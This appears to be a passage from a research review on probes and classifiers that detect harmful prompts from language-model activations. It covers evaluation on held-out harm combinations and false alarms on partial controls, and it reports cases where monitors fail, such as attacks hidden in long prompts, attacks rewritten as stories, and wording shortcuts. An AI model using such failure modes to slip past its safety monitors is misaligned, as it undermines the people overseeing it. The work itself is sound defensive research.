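The 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails form 91 pairs and 364 triples. Testing a pair takes four kinds of prompt (both harms, each harm alone, and neither), and testing a triple takes eight. With 50 prompts of each kind, testing every pair would take 91 × 4 × 50 = 18,200 prompts, and testing every triple would take 364 × 8 × 50 = 145,600. Developers are unlikely to write training data for all of these pairs and triples, so a detector in use will receive prompts with combinations it was not trained on.

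To test a detector on new combinations, a researcher could train it on 70 of the category pairs and keep 21 for testing, chosen so that each category appears in ten training pairs and three test pairs. The training set would then include every category but none of the test pairs. Randomly dividing the prompts wouldn't achieve this, because nearly every pair would end up in both sets.

Some held-out pairs should be harmless, because otherwise a detector could score well by flagging any prompt that touches on two sensitive subjects, even a history question about a threat and somebody's private letters. Researchers could also focus on pairs that a model is likely to handle badly. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicts such failures from the geometry of the separate concepts, although its opening example is about notable deaths in Russian-language text, not combined harms.

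Even if none of the 91 pairs interacted, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag between four and five of them on average. Rahul and colleagues therefore chose a threshold meant to keep the chance of any false positive across all their comparisons at or below 5%.

### Measuring false alarms on partial controls

A detector can have a high overall AUROC even if it can't distinguish harmful prompts from partial controls, which are harmless prompts that contain only one part of the harm. Suppose a test has 10,000 harmless prompts, of which 200 are partial controls and 9,800 contain neither part. A detector that ranks every harmful prompt above those 9,800, but does no better than chance against the partial controls, has an AUROC of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

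A detector can miss fewer harmful prompts by raising more false alarms, so it is more informative to fix recall at, say, 90% and report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on conversations that start harmlessly and gradually turn into a request for a cyberattack, and on similar conversations that stay harmless. The table compares two linear probes, one that averages the scores of all tokens and one that takes the highest value of a running average.

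| Linear probe | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| average of all tokens | 63% | 8% |
| highest running average | 5% | 75% |

The second probe catches far more attacks, but it also flags most of the harmless conversations, so these figures don't show which probe better distinguishes attacks from harmless conversations. Comparing their false alarms at the same recall would show this.

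Researchers should also report recall at a threshold chosen before the test. A detector may rank the prompts in a new combination correctly but score them all so low that it misses most of the harmful ones.

### Why perfect training accuracy means little

A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, one for each coordinate. If there are fewer training prompts than that, the probe can usually separate them perfectly whatever the labels are. To give n prompts the scores y₁ to yₙ, the weights w have to satisfy

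w·h₁ = y₁, w·h₂ = y₂, …, w·hₙ = yₙ

These equations have a solution when n is at most 4,096 and none of the activations is a weighted sum of the others. One prompt from each row of the driving example gives four equations with 4,096 unknowns. A probe can therefore fit the XOR labels even if the model doesn't represent XOR, because the four prompts also differ in incidental ways. It could fit randomly assigned labels just as easily.

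The risk is greater for a *polynomial probe*, which assigns weights to products of coordinates or concept scores as well as to the individual values. With 4,096 coordinates, there are about 8.4 million pairwise products, including squares.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 subcategories of harm, each on data from ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. It reports high accuracy on held-out data, but only a tenth of the data was held out. That is about two prompts' worth per subcategory, which is too little to show how well a probe would work on prompts worded differently.

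### Failures on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that testing a detector on data similar to its training data can be misleading. They trained a linear classifier on the last token's activation from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using at most 500 prompts each from one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets. They then tested the classifier on other datasets. The table shows its accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

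| Harmful training data | Same datasets | New harmless (Dolly) | New harmful (HarmBench) | New harmful (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the drops across all their models as 15 to 99 percentage points. Their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on new harmless prompts and 56 to 99 points on new harmful ones, so the classifiers failed mainly by missing harm. The classifier may have learned to treat questions as harmful, which could explain the second row. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while both AdvBench and the harmless training prompts are mostly instructions.

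Other experiments support the idea that the classifiers relied on patterns of wording. A classifier that counts words and short phrases, and uses no activations, was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar datasets. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt and keep the structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, the classifiers flagged at most 17% of the prompts.

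These replacements are much like partial controls, since they keep the form of the request but remove the harm. Some are rather unnatural because the researchers asked for similar-sounding words, and this unnaturalness may explain some of the errors. Trigger words also caused false alarms, with a false-positive rate between 40% and 80% on the harmless XSTest questions, such as the one about killing a Python process.

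This is strong evidence against training on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and weaker evidence against linear probes in general. A small neural network trained on the same data failed in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so they could distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones even though the classifiers had learned something else. All of these experiments used ordinary safety data.

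### Better results on the actions of AI agents

Linear probes did much better in *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026). The study covers AI agents that use tools to do things like send messages or make payments. Each example is a record of everything the agent read and did. Jiao and Anderson trained one probe on six benchmarks and compared it with guard models, which are separate language models trained to judge safety. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the safe and unsafe classes and then over the six benchmarks.

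| Detector | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| probe using several layers, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |

Both columns use the guard model as released, so its scores differ only because the test examples differ. The probe's large lead in the first column comes partly from having learned how each benchmark labels its examples. On a benchmark absent from training, one linear probe is slightly better than the guard model and the other is slightly worse.

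Even so, these probes seem to have learned more than Wang and colleagues' probes did. Each benchmark contains both safe and unsafe examples, so a probe can't do well just by recognising which dataset an example came from.

Jiao and Anderson also ran a matched test in which the danger depends on how two things are related. In one example, a user gives an agent a username and password to post a summary. In the safe version, the tool's description labels the two fields. In the unsafe version, the fields are called only "u" and "p", so nothing shows which one is for the password. The messages and the agent's action are the same in both versions.

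The guard models' own scores were no better than chance on 180 such pairs. A difference-of-means direction in Qwen3-4B ranked the unsafe version higher in 98% of held-out pairs. The direction might only have been detecting poorly described tools, so as a partial control, the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never used. The direction ranked this control version above the original 54% of the time, close to chance, and ranked the unsafe version above the control 96% of the time.

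This is good evidence that a linear direction can detect whether a problem applies to the tool in use. But the test covers only two ways of making a description less clear, and both were also in the data used to find the direction. The researchers also did not rerun the agents to see whether the unclear descriptions caused mistakes.

Detectors transferred less well across different kinds of risk. Jiao and Anderson trained separate detectors for openly harmful content and for unsafe tool use, after removing the direction that distinguishes unsafe examples in general. Each detector had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own kind of risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank safe examples above unsafe ones.

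### Probes in commercial systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published results from production work on probes in early 2026. Kramár and colleagues used only test sets that differed from the training data in some way. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when the attack was placed inside a very long prompt. A probe that passed activations through a small neural network and then used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts.

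That probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the linear probe. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt lowered the weighted error rate to 2.0%, but costs more than 10,000 times as much. That probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

Anthropic had more success with a linear probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, averaging its scores over 16 tokens at a time. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The people who wrote these attempts had not contributed to the training data. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, nearly as low a rate as with a classifier built from a small Claude model.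 However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, the test's closest equivalent to partial controls, than that classifier did.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier. During a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone.

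These systems suggest that a linear probe can be good enough to detect one well-defined kind of harm when trained on plenty of varied data. Neither company tested harms that depend on several safety dimensions. Lee and colleagues found that standard directions detected combined harms in images and text with an AUROC of up to about 1.0. However, random directions averaged about 0.65, and successful detection did not show what controls refusal.

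### The comparison that is still needed

No published test seems to compare a single direction, logical rules, polynomial probes and polytopes on the same held-out combinations. The four methods would probably fail in different ways.

| Detector | What training provides | On a held-out pair |
|---|---|---|
| one direction | one weight per coordinate | works if the separate effects add up suitably, or if the model represents the danger of different pairs in a similar way |
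| logical rules | a detector for each concept | works only if somebody has written a rule for the pair |
| polynomial probe on concept scores | a weight for each concept and each product | has no learned weight for the new product |
| polytope | facets around the unsafe training examples | works only if an existing facet also excludes the new pair |

A polynomial probe on 14 concept scores has 91 weights for products of two different scores, one for each pair. If violence and privacy never occur together in training, the product of their scores is always close to zero. Changing its weight then has almost no effect on the training error, so ordinary training leaves the weight near zero. When the combination appears after training, the probe can use only the two separate scores. A polynomial probe on the raw activations might generalise better, because different pairs can share coordinates,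 but it would have far more weights to fit.

A fair comparison would train every method on the same prompts and use activations from the same model, layers and tokens. It would also have to account for differences in supervision, because rules and polynomial probes on concept scores need labels for each concept, while a direction or a polytope can learn from safe and unsafe labels alone. Researchers could run the test once with concept scores for all four methods and once with raw activations for the methods that can use them.

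If someone writes a rule for a held-out pair, the detector gets information about that combination that the other methods don't have. The researchers could therefore report two results, one with rules only for the training pairs and one with rules written from the safety policy by someone who hasn't seen the test prompts.

Researchers could use ten of the 70 training pairs to choose settings such as the number of facets, leaving the 21 test pairs untouched until the end. For each method, they would report recall at the threshold chosen in advance, and false positives at 90% recall on prompts with each part alone, with neither part, and with harmless pairs. Repeating the whole procedure with different test pairs would show how much the results depend on the choice of test pairs.

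Tests should include two baselines that take little compute. A classifier that only counts words would show whether wording alone is enough to predict the label, as it was in the datasets that Wang and colleagues studied. Asking the model directly whether each prompt is safe would show whether a probe's errors occur because the model itself misjudges the prompt.

If polytopes or polynomial probes beat one direction on new prompts from the training pairs but not on the held-out pairs, they have probably learned only the particular combinations in the training data. They could still be useful for harms developers already know about. If one direction does as well as these detectors on the held-out pairs and their partial controls, the model has probably already combined the dimensions, and the more complicated detectors would add little.
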